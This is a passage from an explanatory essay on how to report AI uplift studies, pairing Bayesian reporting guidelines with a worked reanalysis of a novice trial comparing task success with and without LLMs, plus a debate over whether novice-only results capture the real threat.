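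McCaslin and colleagues also give provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Evaluators should say clearly what a study does and doesn't have the power to show, especially if it is small. They should also describe how they chose participants, how much AI training those participants had, and whether the models' safeguards were on.

For the statistics, Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, combines earlier guidelines with more detailed advice and a long worked example. He wrote his guidelines because surveys had shown that published analyses often lack important information. *A tutorial on the what, why, and how of Bayesian analysis* lists the seven items of a shorter checklist called ROBUST. Three of them say that authors should state the prior, justify it and show how the results change under other priors. The other four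 cover the statistical model, the technique used to fit it, the central estimate and its uncertainty. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* adds that readers need the prior's mathematical form and exact values, in enough detail to repeat the analysis.

Even in medicine, researchers often leave out their prior's values. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* checked 37 articles against the ROBUST list. Of these, 35 gave the statistical model, but only 21 gave the prior's values and only 11 tested other priors. Twenty-seven justified their prior, so at least six justified a prior without giving its values. Hong and colleagues' paper also leaves out the priors' values and any results under other priors.

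The table shows how a one-page report on the trial's core tasks might look. The figures use uniform priors on the two success rates unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Counts | 4 of 77 people succeeded with LLMs, 5 of 76 without |
| Risk ratio | Median 0.81, 95% credible interval 0.24 to 2.7 |
| Risk difference | Mean −1.4 percentage points, 95% upper bound about 5 points |
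| Exceedance curve | 36% chance of a ratio above 1, 7% above 2, 2% above 3 |
| Chance of a doubling under other priors | 0.8% sceptical, 8% flat on the log ratio, 25% forecast-based |
| Registered analysis | Fisher's exact test, one-sided p = 0.759 |
| Analysis chosen after the results | Hierarchical model of five tasks, ratio 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) |
| Gap between study and threat | Novices only, mid-2025 models, equipment and materials supplied, separate tasks |

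The report should also say when the team registered each part of the plan. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants started work. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before they knew who was in which arm. That order protects the registered test but not the hierarchical model, so the table lists the two separately.

The last row may matter most, because the probabilities in the other rows don't account for it. Participants could read online discussions but couldn't post questions or send emails, whereas a real attacker could ask a specialist for help under a false pretext. The forum critic suggested giving both arms every realistic tool, except LLMs for the comparison group. The critic also argued that people with some expertise will benefit from better models before novices do, so a safety team that waits for novice uplift will notice the danger late.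 A commenter replied that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill millions, the United States would have about 300 such people but only 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. The trial included no experts, so a more precise posterior from the same novices couldn't settle that argument.
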